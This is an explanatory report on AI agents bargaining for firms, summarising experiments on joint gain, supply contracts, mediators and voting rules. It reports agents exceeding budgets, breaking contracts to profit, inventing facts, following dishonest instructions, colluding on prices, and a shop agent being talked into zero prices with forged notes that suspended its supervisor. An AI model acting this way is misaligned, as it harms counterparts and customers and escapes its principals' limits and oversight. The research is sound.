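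Both agents in this example know that a good deal exists, but they don't know how to divide the gains. Any price from 40 to 80 would work if both named it, and they can't tell from the figures which one to choose. This is the same problem as in the Nash demand game, where two players get nothing if their claims add up to more than the total available.

The models' prices fit this explanation. With exact values, every model asked for more above its costs when selling, and every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below its values when buying. The auctions still paired the right buyers with the right sellers. If every profitable pair had traded, each model would have reached more than 99% of the maximum. Most of the losses came from markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a large gain, which left more to bargain over. Where that gain was small, exact values helped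 several models find a price at which they could trade.

This auction is a harsh setting because agents can't recover from an excessive demand. Erdogan and colleagues also ran each model at low reasoning effort in only 30 markets. But the losses weren't limited to auctions between copies of the same model. When GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3 were paired with one another, all six pairings did worse with exact values, by 5 to 15 percentage points.

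### When one side gains more than it should

Agents that can talk and make counteroffers may still lose joint gain by agreeing on the wrong trade. Suppose agent A has three units of wood and agent B has three units of steel. Per unit, A values wood at 10 and steel at 90, while B values wood at 60 and steel at 40. If they swap everything, A gains 240 and B gains 60.

If B knows only that A prefers steel, it can't tell how much wood A would give for steel. If B knows A's exact values, it can calculate that A would still profit from giving all three units of wood for one unit of steel. That trade gives A a gain of 60 and more than doubles B's gain, to 140, but it lowers the joint gain from 300 to 200.

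Several of the strongest models made more offers of this kind when they had exact values. In markets that gave the second agent the better opportunity, GPT-6 Sol went from making 0.63 of these offers per negotiation to 1.50. The second agent's gain rose by 11 percentage points of the maximum, while the other agent's fell by 23. Over all 90 markets, GPT-6 Sol's joint gain fell from 97.7% to 90.8%.

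Weaker traders benefited from the same information. Claude Sonnet 5's joint gain rose from 72.1% to 85.6% and GPT-6 Luna's from 68.9% to 79.0%, because they had been missing good trades. Exact values also helped when good trades were harder to find. With ten goods instead of two, nine of the ten models achieved more joint gain with exact values than with rankings, and GPT-5.1's rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. Both people and models also negotiated more effectively when they shared cost data, according to a supply-chain study summarized in *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour* by the warehouse-equipment company Mecalux.

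When only price is at stake, giving bargainers exact values can make agreement more likely but the split more lopsided. Copies of Grok 4.7 that haggled for up to six messages agreed 80% of the time when they were told only whether a profitable price existed, and every time when they were given the exact values. But when they had exact values, whoever made the first offer took most of the gain, 99% for sellers and 83% for buyers.

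A firm would prefer that only its own agent had this information. In auctions where only one side knew the exact figures, that side got a larger share of the joint gain with all four models tested. In two-message haggling, however, sellers who knew the buyer's value benefited when they made the first offer, but when the buyer went first, knowing it didn't help sellers with nine of the ten models.

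### Why an intermediary can use what bargainers can't

Exact values help a negotiator find a good trade and also claim more of it, so it matters who receives them. Erdogan and colleagues tested this in 30 of the two-good markets by adding a third copy of the model as a mediator. They told it to maximize the joint gain, and it could only propose a single trade, which each agent could privately accept or refuse. In the social dilemmas that Tewolde and colleagues studied, by contrast, agents could delegate to mediators.

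When given exact values, the mediator came close to the maximum joint gain. When negotiating directly in the same markets, all four models tested did worse with exact values than with rankings. When the mediator had less information, it did worse than direct negotiation, because the agents could learn about each other as they talked and the mediator couldn't ask them questions. The mediator also had a different goal and procedure, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who holds the information.

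The people in Yang and Nyarko's experiment were also protected because they already had a deal. In the example with wood and steel, A accepts a gain of 60 because refusing would leave it with nothing. If A and B had already agreed to swap everything, A would refuse that trade and keep its gain of 240. B could then use what it knew about A's values only to suggest a deal that was better for both than the first.

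A firm could apply this by letting its agent bargain over price without revealing the firm's limits, then having both sides' full preferences sent to an intermediary once they reach a deal. Nobody has tested that sequence with AI agents on both sides. Agents that expected a second stage might bargain differently in the first, for example by holding back useful terms in the hope of a better price.

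### Vetoes in group bargaining

With three or more parties, the voting rule determines whether some can make a deal at another's expense. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of a model represent three groups, each told to get the best result for its own group. One representative, the proposer, chose a plan from a list, and all three voted on it. If the plan was rejected, every group got a fallback payoff. The table shows the plans in one game.

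| Plan | Proposer's group | Second group | Third group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 |
| Requested by the second group | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 |
| Offered by the proposer | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 |

The vote had to be unanimous. The second group voted no because it would have lost 9 points, so everyone got the fallback. The proposer ended with 41 points, but the other compromise would have given its group 57 and left everyone better off.

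A majority vote would have passed the proposer's plan. That plan also has the largest total in this game, so a test that scored only joint gain would favor majority voting even though one group loses. The other two groups would have gained 65 points between them, more than enough to make up for the second group's 9-point loss, but the rules didn't allow transfers. A binding contract like those Tewolde and colleagues tested could have provided for them.

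Ali compared majority and unanimous voting with GPT-4.1 in 12 games where the groups' interests conflicted, each played under two message conditions. With majority voting, 15 of 24 offers passed, and all 15 harmed a group. With unanimous voting, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. Vetoes prevented all the harmful deals but rarely led the proposer to offer a better one.

The proposers' choices were the main obstacle to agreement. In 60 later games with Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, the group that stood to lose always requested a plan that would benefit everyone. The proposer saw this request, all the payoffs and a reminder that it needed three yes votes, yet a plan that benefited everyone passed in only six games. The number rose to 31 when the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, which it could have worked out from the payoffs. Voters approved all 37 offers that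 benefited everyone and blocked all 83 that would have harmed one group.

Even 31 of 60 is a poor result, because two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone, so a proposer that picked at random would have offered one of them about half the time. A rule that automatically put the requested plan to a vote would have offered one in all 60 games, though Ali didn't test that rule. The proposer could see every group's payoffs in these games, but in a real negotiation it would first have to find out what each side stood to gain.

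## How do AI agents perform when they bargain for firms?

In simulated supply negotiations, the strongest models almost always reach deals that are profitable for both sides. Weaker models sometimes sign contracts that lose money, and even strong ones write poor contracts when costs and deliveries are uncertain.

Firms use AI negotiators mainly because they have more suppliers than their staff can negotiate with. Human Progress' *Contract negotiation bots could soon be on both sides of the table* describes how Walmart and the shipping company Maersk use bots to negotiate with "tail-end vendors", the many small suppliers whose low-value deals make up most of a company's contracts. Remko Van Hoek and Mary Lacity, whose book it cites, write that one bot can run 2,000 negotiations at once. If nobody would otherwise have negotiated a contract, an agent is useful as long as it gets better terms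 than the supplier's standard offer without agreeing to anything harmful, even if a skilled buyer would have done better.

PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators on a large scale and that the contracts are binding. Other claims come from companies that sell the software. For example, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites the website of Pactum, the vendor, for its claim that Walmart uses AI agents with thousands of suppliers. *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) describes a more limited use, in which procurement staff let the first such tools negotiate non-critical purchases.

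Some firms let AI prepare a deal but not conclude it. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics, describes a multinational utility that uses software from Luminance to find contracts it could renew early at a discount. The software drafts the renewal but doesn't send it.

None of this shows that the agents bargain well. Experiments give better evidence, because researchers can calculate what each deal was worth.

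### A supply contract with a hidden forecast

Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents for *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (July 2026). A seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both earn nothing if they fail to agree.

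In Bergemann and colleagues' price tournament, the joint gain from a sale was fixed, but here it depends on the quantity. If the buyer expects demand of 80, the best order is 80 units. Actual demand varies, so the buyer will sell about 76 of them on average, for $4,560. All 80 cost $2,400 to make, which leaves a joint gain of $2,160. If the buyer expects demand of 40, the best order is 40 units and the joint gain is about $960.

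A buyer with high demand can sometimes profit by hiding it. Suppose the seller can claim 90% of the joint gain it believes is available. A buyer that admits to high demand keeps $216 of the $2,160 joint gain. If it pretends that demand is low, it buys 40 units for about $2,064, resells them for $2,400 and keeps $336. The joint gain falls to $1,200 because the buyer orders too few units.

Liang and Xu compared the agents with the game's theoretical equilibrium, in which each side makes its best offer given what it can infer from the other's. In equilibrium, when the seller goes first, a high-demand buyer accepts the offer, while a low-demand buyer refuses it and makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. When the buyer goes first, the two sides agree in the first round. They therefore need 1.25 rounds on average, and they achieve nearly all of the possible joint gain.

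### Where agents create and lose value

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba first bargained with copies of themselves. They reached a deal 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the maximum joint gain, but took almost three rounds on average. The table shows seven of the nine. A losing deal is one in which at least one side should expect to lose money.

| Model | Joint gain | Rounds | Buyer's share | Losing deals |
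|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.8% | 3.31 | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.1% | 3.11 | 51% | near 0% |
| Qwen3 Max | 98.7% | 3.75 | 91% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.7% | 2.45 | 44% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.2% | 2.68 | 38% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 89.8% | 2.48 | 53% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.6% | 3.40 | 40% | 36.2% |

Overall, the agents missed 4.6 percentage points of the possible joint gain. Poor contract terms, mainly the wrong quantity, accounted for 2.9 points, failed negotiations for 1.1, and deals in which one side lost money for only 0.6. Such deals barely affect the joint gain because one side's loss is mostly the other side's profit.

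The prompt told every agent not to accept a loss. In 79% of the losing deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn, and in the other 21%, the seller accepted less than its costs. The buyer's mistake is easy to make. A buyer that expects demand of 80 and orders 80 units might count on selling them all at $60 each, for $4,800, and agree to pay $4,700. But it will sell fewer units when demand falls short and can't sell more when demand is higher, so its expected revenue is only $4,560, which leaves an expected loss of $140.

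GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 14B, which signed most of the losing deals, were the only models in the study that didn't reason before answering. They were also the oldest, so the study can't show whether the lack of reasoning was the cause. Liang and Xu recommend that a program check both sides' profits before a contract from a weaker model takes effect.

The extra rounds are harder to judge. In the main experiment, each agent's prompt stated how patient both sides were. A patience of 0.9 meant that a deal lost 10% of its value with every round. With this discounting, delay reduced the agents' joint gain by 21 to 34 percentage points of the maximum, depending on the level of patience. Qwen3 Max drops to last place with 51% of the maximum after discounting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash leads with 79%.

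A round between two agents takes seconds, so these losses don't represent money a firm would actually lose. Liang and Xu call the measure a stress test. Delay would cost a firm real money if, for example, a manager had to approve every offer. When the researchers removed all mention of patience from the prompts, the talks lasted longer (4.0 rounds instead of 3.4), but the joint gain hardly changed.

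### Which side keeps the gain

Strong models differed far more in how they divided the gain than in how much they created. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in bargaining over a single price. When Qwen3 Max bargained with itself, the buyer took 91% of the gain, which could mean that the model is a tough buyer, a soft seller or both. Liang and Xu's negotiations between different models help to distinguish these explanations. The table shows the buyer's share for each pairing. The figure for GPT-5.2 selling to Qwen3 Max is calculated from the published averages.

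| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3 Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3 Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Qwen3 Max got a larger share of the gain as the buyer than GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro did, whichever model was selling. As the seller, it got the smallest share, whichever model was buying. Liang and Xu describe Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest model in mixed pairings, and it got the most across both roles. But a firm that only buys would have kept more of the gain with Qwen3 Max, while one that only sells would have done about equally well with GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro.

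Qwen3 Max's weakness as a seller also reduced the joint gain. Pairs reached 92% to 94% of the maximum when it sold to the other two models, compared with more than 98% when it bought from them.

Patience affected how the gain was split more than the choice of model did. In self-play, buyers took 40% of the gain when they were much less patient than the seller and 71% when they were much more patient. In equilibrium, they would have taken about 13% and 91%. All nine models split the gain more evenly than theory predicts, so a firm would have lost less by being impatient and gained less by being patient.

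Since the patience figure is a line in the prompt, a firm could give its agent a false one. When the true figure was 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers if the prompt stated it. As buyers, five of the nine earned more when the prompt understated their patience. GPT-4o mini gained $278 and GPT-5 mini $234. These gains are probably overstated, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results. The other agent was also given the false figure as fact, whereas a real supplier would have no reason to believe it.

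The way agents communicate can change how buyers and sellers split the gain. When agents could exchange only numbers, GPT-5 mini's buyers took 51% of the gain instead of 42%. The shares of five other models showed no detectable change. The average joint gain fell slightly, to 92.8% of the maximum.

### The principal's interest as a standard

Liang and Xu argue that a firm should ask whether an agent serves its principal's interests rather than whether it bargains like a person. An agent's offers determine what the firm pays, and an agent that deals with thousands of suppliers repeats its mistakes thousands of times. With a theoretical benchmark, researchers can tell whether an agent created value, gave it to the other side or destroyed it. A comparison with people makes these outcomes harder to tell apart, because people also do all three.

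This is a good argument for judging agents by what they earn, but not by how close they come to the equilibrium. As a buyer in mixed pairings, Gemini 3 Pro was the farthest of the three models from the equilibrium, taking 21.5 percentage points more than predicted. The equilibrium assumes that both sides play it, so an agent facing a counterpart that concedes too much serves its principal better by asking for more.

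Someone also has to define the principal's interest. In this study, it was the profit from one contract, with no other supplier to turn to and no future business to protect. A real buyer may also need a supplier to stay solvent or to help out in a shortage. Whether an agent bargains like a person can also matter when its counterpart is a person, who may turn down a profitable offer because it seems unfair.

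### The same negotiation with people and with models

In *Private Information and Dynamic Bargaining in Supply Chains*, Davis and Hyndman (2021) studied how people bargain when only the supplier knows its production cost. Theory predicted that every supplier would earn at least half of the total profit, but suppliers with high costs earned only 20%, because buyers bargained as if every supplier had the lowest cost.

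Suppose a product resells for $10 and costs the supplier either $2 or $5 to make. A buyer that assumes the lower cost might offer $6 to split the $8 gain equally. If the cost is $5, the supplier earns only $1 of a $5 gain, or 20%. High-cost suppliers did much better when they could prove their costs to the buyer. Keeping costs private made the talks longer but didn't cause more of them to fail.

In *Talking terms*, a 2026 article in *Decision Sciences*, Kirshner, Pan and Wu gave AI agents a version of this negotiation. According to Mecalux, the agents worked in eight groups of three suppliers and three retailers, and costs and prices changed at random between negotiations. The researchers compared the agents with Davis and Hyndman's participants on the agreed wholesale price, the quantity, the efficiency of the supply chain (its joint gain) and the supplier's share of the profit.

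The agents generally bargained much as people did, using simple rules to decide when to make an offer or concede. But they were more eager to agree, which made the supply chain more efficient and could also divide the profit less equally. Mecalux reports that suppliers' margins shrank as their costs rose, especially with AI agents, because the agents accepted less profitable deals. Hiding the supplier's cost made the agents less efficient.

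Kirshner and colleagues suggest that the agents treat any agreement as better than none. In a one-off exercise, that is correct if the deal makes a profit. But it would be costly for a supplier with a good outside option, so a firm should tell its agent what that option is worth. Liang and Xu describe a similar need in Chen and Huang's *Haggling with a Bot* (2026), in which people played retailers and models played suppliers. The models reproduced many patterns of bargaining between people, but they bargained stably only when their instructions set a minimum profit.

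Kirshner and colleagues found that suppliers could get better results when their agents believed that costs were higher than they really were. For example, an agent that thinks a unit costs $4 will refuse an offer of $3.50, even if the true cost is $2. The agent doesn't need to lie, because the supplier has deceived it about the cost. The supplier's gain came at the expense of the retailer and the supply chain as a whole.

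### When a good contract goes wrong

A deal that looks good to both sides at signing can still fail when they carry it out. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tests whether agents plan for this. In its simulation, ContractSim, a customer and a caterer negotiate weekly deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup. Payment weeks and production weeks then alternate for 11 weeks. Ingredient prices can change, some of the caterer's orders may arrive short and unused ingredients may spoil. Only the caterer knows how likely these problems are, and the two sides can't renegotiate.

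The table shows average results for one week, ignoring leftovers, under an invented contract for four pizzas a week at $6 each. It compares two sets of conditions from ContractSim. In stable conditions, the ingredients for a pizza cost $4 and the customer values it at $12. In the most uncertain conditions, the ingredients cost $6 on average, and anywhere from half to all of each order arrives. The caterer pays for the full order however much arrives.

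| Conditions | Caterer orders ingredients for | Pizzas delivered | Caterer's gain | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 4 pizzas | 4 | $8 | $24 |
| Uncertain | 4 pizzas | 2.3 | $0 | $4 |
| Uncertain | 8 pizzas | 4 | −$24 | $24 |

Both sides do well in stable conditions. In uncertain conditions, a caterer that orders ingredients for four pizzas has a 4% chance of delivering all four, because the mozzarella, basil and tomatoes must each arrive in full. Ordering twice as much guarantees all four but costs $48, double what the customer pays.

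A contract can allow for such problems. If tomatoes run short, for instance, a substitution clause would let the caterer use the remaining mozzarella and basil for pasta. Other clauses can reduce the next payment after a short delivery or move the missing dishes to a later week.

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in every combination under six sets of conditions. Sajja and Zimmermann then calculated what each contract would be worth if both sides carried it out as well as they could, each complying as long as the other did. The agents agreed in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been with no contract.

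Nearly all the failures to benefit both sides came from uncertainty. Under the four less uncertain sets of conditions, all nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. Under the two most uncertain sets, seven pairings did so when the customer placed a high value on the food, but only three did when the customer valued it less. These counts are rough because each pairing negotiated only three times under each set of conditions.

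The agents added clauses for unexpected events only when their prompts encouraged it, but their contracts were then hardly any easier to fulfil. Although the caterers knew the risks, between 11% and 31% of their proposals weren't feasible, compared with less than 4% of the customers' proposals.

A simple program found better contracts than the models did. It started with high demands, lowered them on a schedule and made random changes to the other side's last offer. The comparison gives the program an advantage, because Sajja and Zimmermann ran it with many minimum demands and plotted its best contracts, while the models' results are averages. But it shows that two sides could reach good contracts in the most uncertain conditions without revealing their private information.

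Sajja and Zimmermann tested separately whether agents keep their side of a contract. They gave the models 180 prepared contracts and a programmed partner that complied as long as the model did. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke 90% of the contracts, typically by withholding the final payment after all the food had arrived. As the caterer, Claude Opus 5 broke 42%, GPT-5.6 Sol 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 16%. The models were no less likely to break contracts that were easy to fulfil.

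The agents were prompted only to maximize their own results, and breaking contracts usually helped them do it. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol ended with $366 in food and money, compared with $344 for a program that kept its contracts. A firm that judged its agent by the profit from a single contract would count this as a success, but the supplier would probably stop dealing with the firm and might sue.

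Some agents also kept to a contract for too long. As a caterer whose customer never paid, Claude Opus 5 lost about $20 before it stopped buying ingredients, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing.

Instructions could prevent most breaches. When Sajja and Zimmermann prohibited the agents from breaking a contract first or told them that the two sides would deal with each other again, the breach rate fell to between 3% and 13%. With both instructions, customers earned about as much as the program that complied, but caterers earned much less than it did.

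## Which weaknesses matter most when a firm delegates bargaining?

For a firm with a strong current model, the weaknesses that matter most are that its agent has too little information about what the firm wants and that a determined counterpart can talk the agent into a bad deal. Buying a better model doesn't reliably fix either problem. The firm can also lose money if the other side has a stronger agent or if its own agent exceeds a spending limit, but it can address the first by upgrading its model and the second by enforcing the limit in software. Collusion between sellers' agents is harder to correct because the sellers profit from the higher prices their customers pay.

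### When the other side has a better agent

A weak agent can cost a seller most of its profit. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over the prices of 50 electronic devices, vehicles and properties. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The table covers 39 negotiations in which every pairing shown reached a sale. The changes in payment are calculated from the published averages.

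| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

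The 14% that Zhu, Sun and colleagues describe as lost profit is the fall in the price paid, so the loss of profit is much larger. Suppose a phone retails for $1,000 and costs the seller $800. At the average discounts in the table, DeepSeek-R1 would sell it to a copy of itself for $939 and make $139. GPT-3.5 would sell it for about $827 and make $27, which is 81% less.

GPT-3.5 was already old in 2025, so few firms would face a gap that wide today. But models of the same generation also differ. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in December 2025. Each agent had $100 and instructions based on a short interview, and nobody could intervene once trading began. Anthropic ran the market four times. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

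For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average than Haiku as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, when the average price was about $20. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle for $38, with the same seller and buyer.

People didn't reliably notice the difference. Anthropic showed participants their results from all four runs and asked them to rank the runs before revealing which model had represented whom. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair. A survey this small could have missed a moderate preference for Opus. But these people could compare several versions of the same market, whereas a firm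 normally sees only the deal its own agent made.

A firm can make that comparison by running the same practice negotiations through several models before choosing one, but this doesn't help a small supplier that can't afford the best model. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* interview with Michelle Vaccaro, who led the negotiation competition described earlier. She said strong models could give bargaining skill to people who could never pay for a representative, but warned that the gap could widen if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

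In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) also warn of greater inequality and consider auctions as a fairer way to allocate resources. Skill at haggling matters less in an auction, but the agents that Erdogan and colleagues tested in one often missed worthwhile trades.

### When the agent doesn't know what its principal wants

Even a skilled negotiator can make a bad deal if it misunderstands its principal. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and then sent an agent to trade for them. To check how well the agents understood their principals, Anthropic compared each agent's ranking of ten books with its principal's. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs of books.

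The agents got about 27 of the 45 possible pairs of ten books right, only four or five more than they would have by guessing, though Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Anthropic concludes that the agents traded well with what they knew about their principals, and that the market fell short mostly because of what they didn't know.

The same mistake in a supply contract would cost money. Suppose a buyer values early delivery at 40 and a longer warranty at 10, and each costs the supplier 15. An agent that knows this could pay 20 extra for early delivery, which gains the buyer 20 and the supplier 5. An agent that reverses the two values would pay 20 extra for the warranty instead. The supplier still gains 5, but the buyer loses 10, so the joint gain is −5 instead of 25. The agent would report success, and the transcript would not reveal the mistake.

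PieArena can't test for this problem because its agents receive exact scoring rules. The problem did appear in Project Deal, where one agent bought the same snowboard that its principal already owned.

Anthropic then re-ran the book markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model mattered more. According to Colliander, 201 employees took part. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half also had to make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Haiku to Opus improved results by about 0.12.

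These results seem to conflict with those of Imas and colleagues, whose agents all used the same model but got very different results depending on who wrote their instructions. Both findings can hold if an agent benefits more from knowing what its principal wants than from being told to be tough. Project Deal offers some support for this. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews, and their items may also have been better.

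Colliander reports that the Project Swap researchers suggest certifying agents, much as brokers must pass a licensing exam, and testing whether an agent has understood its client. A firm could run its own test of understanding. Before the talks begin, a purchasing manager and the agent would separately rank the same ten possible contracts, then discuss the pairs on which they disagree. This takes more of the manager's time than a five-minute chat, so it makes more sense for a large contract than for thousands of small ones.

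### When the agent breaks a limit

*The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a case from an experiment by Zhu, Sun and colleagues. A buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that typically sells for $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount and agreed to pay $900. It should have made no deal if the seller would not go down to $500.

The experiment included budgets as low as 80% of the wholesale cost to test whether agents would walk away. The table shows how often each model bought over budget or sold below cost, with all five budget levels combined.

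| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

The two weakest bargainers broke their limits most often, but o3, the strongest, went over budget more often than GPT-4o mini. Agents went over budget only when the budget was below the retail price. Newer models seem more careful, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro signed no loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's supply negotiations.

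A generous budget can lead a buying agent to overpay. Average discounts were almost 9 percentage points smaller with the highest budget than with the lowest, partly because a buyer with a budget below the retail price can only buy at a discount. But when the budget was 20% above retail, some agents paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller how much they could spend. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never did this.

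In the United States, the buyer in the iPhone example would probably have to honor the $900 deal. Under Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted since 1999, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The act's official comments describe such a program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. Section 10 lets individuals undo some mistakes they make with someone else's electronic agent, but it doesn't cover a mistake by the buyer's own agent. General contract law on mistakes might still help.

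A seller that knows something has gone wrong is in a weaker position. Under the United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which countries can choose to adopt, a party can't rely on an action by the other side's system if that system's user could not have expected it and the party knew or should have known this. The rule could protect a shop whose agent gives away a games console, but not a buyer whose budget was secret.

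Existing law largely settles who must pay when an AI model transacts on someone's behalf, so Anthropic goes too far when it writes in Project Deal that legal frameworks for such models "simply don't exist yet". The claim is more accurate about what an agent's developer owes the user when the agent ignores an instruction, which these contract rules leave open.

The practical remedy is to keep the limit out of the model's control. A firm can have ordinary software reject any contract above the budget before it takes effect, or give the agent a payment account that can't exceed it. Either would have stopped the $900 purchase, however persuasive the seller was. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, advises consumers to use today's agents only to search for information. For a firm with thousands of small contracts, a hard limit seems better than giving up the savings.

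### Lies the agent tells and lies it believes

Delegating a task can make people less honest even when they never ask for a lie. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When a machine reported for them and they only set its goal, on a dial from accuracy to profit, more than 80% chose a setting that produced some cheating.

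Telling an agent to "get the best price" is similar to turning that dial toward profit. Most models in PieArena invented facts without being told to, and the person who gave the instruction benefits without having to lie. Models in the die-roll experiments were also more willing than human agents to follow openly dishonest instructions. Of the safeguards that Köbis and colleagues tested, a ban that named the specific dishonest act worked best. A firm should therefore instruct its agent "do not invent rival offers" rather than "be ethical", which leaves more room for interpretation.

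If a firm's AI model lies, the counterpart suffers the loss first, but the firm may have to compensate them. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travelers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

A counterpart can also deceive a firm's agent. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's office, and employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes and other goods at a substantial loss. Anthropic later moved the experiment to the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that nearly 70 journalists took part and twice got Claudius to cut every price to zero, first by persuading it to embrace its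 "communist roots" and later by showing it forged board meeting notes that suspended its AI supervisor's authority. Claudius also ordered a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away, and it ended more than $1,000 in the red.

Most suppliers wouldn't go as far as the journalists, who were trying to break the shop for fun, but suppliers have more money at stake. The forged notes are the more worrying case because businesses do change prices and authority by sending each other documents. An agent should accept such changes only through a channel that counterparts can't write to. A minimum price set in software would also have prevented the zero prices.

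Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses and so has a commercial interest in the subject, has studied subtler forms of persuasion. In *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), seller agents tried to get buyer agents to switch products, for instance from a BMW to a Tesla, across 450 scenarios and six models that can read images. In sales scenarios, adding pictures such as product photos made persuasion about 17% more effective than text alone. Misleading images also swayed larger, more capable models, so upgrading the model may not protect a buyer, and a firm that tests its agent only with text would miss the weakness.

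In another Salesforce study, buyers and sellers negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, warranty, trade-in and delivery date. Agents with information about the other side could identify its priorities with more than 70% accuracy, but they didn't use this knowledge well. Sellers gave buyers their preferred models, colors and interiors while prices moved by less than $1,000. When the researchers told sellers what the buyer cared about most, sellers got worse results, and the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 22%.

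Salesforce attributes the sellers' losses to agreeableness. The same concessions could have been part of a win-win deal if the sellers had asked for something in return. Erdogan and colleagues also saw agents miss deals when they knew more about each other, but mostly because the agents demanded too much. Before giving its agent a file on every supplier, a firm should check which of these mistakes its model makes.

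Persuasion can also spread through a firm's own systems. Venkit and colleagues ran 4,400 simulations of social networks with 18 to 42 agents. A single persuader could shift a whole network, because agents it had convinced began repeating its argument to others. Agents acknowledged changing their minds in fewer than 0.2% of messages, even when their choices had changed. A purchasing department in which one agent summarizes suppliers' claims for another has a similar structure, although it differs greatly from a simulated social network in other ways. Because messages alone would not show where an opinion had come from, Venkit and colleagues recommend also monitoring what agents have seen and what they later decide.

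### When sellers' agents cooperate too well

A deal between two sellers can benefit both and still destroy value, because their customers have no part in it. Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs $20 to make. There are 100 possible customers, and the most each would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $100. Competition keeps the price at $30 until the firms' agents agree to charge $60, which maximizes the firms' combined profit.

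| Price | Units sold | Sellers' joint profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 70 | $700 | $2,450 | $3,150 |
| $60 | 40 | $1,600 | $800 | $2,400 |

The sellers gain $900 and their customers lose $1,650. The $750 difference is lost because 30 customers who would have paid more than the product cost to make no longer buy it. A test that scored only the two agents would count this as a perfect win-win result.

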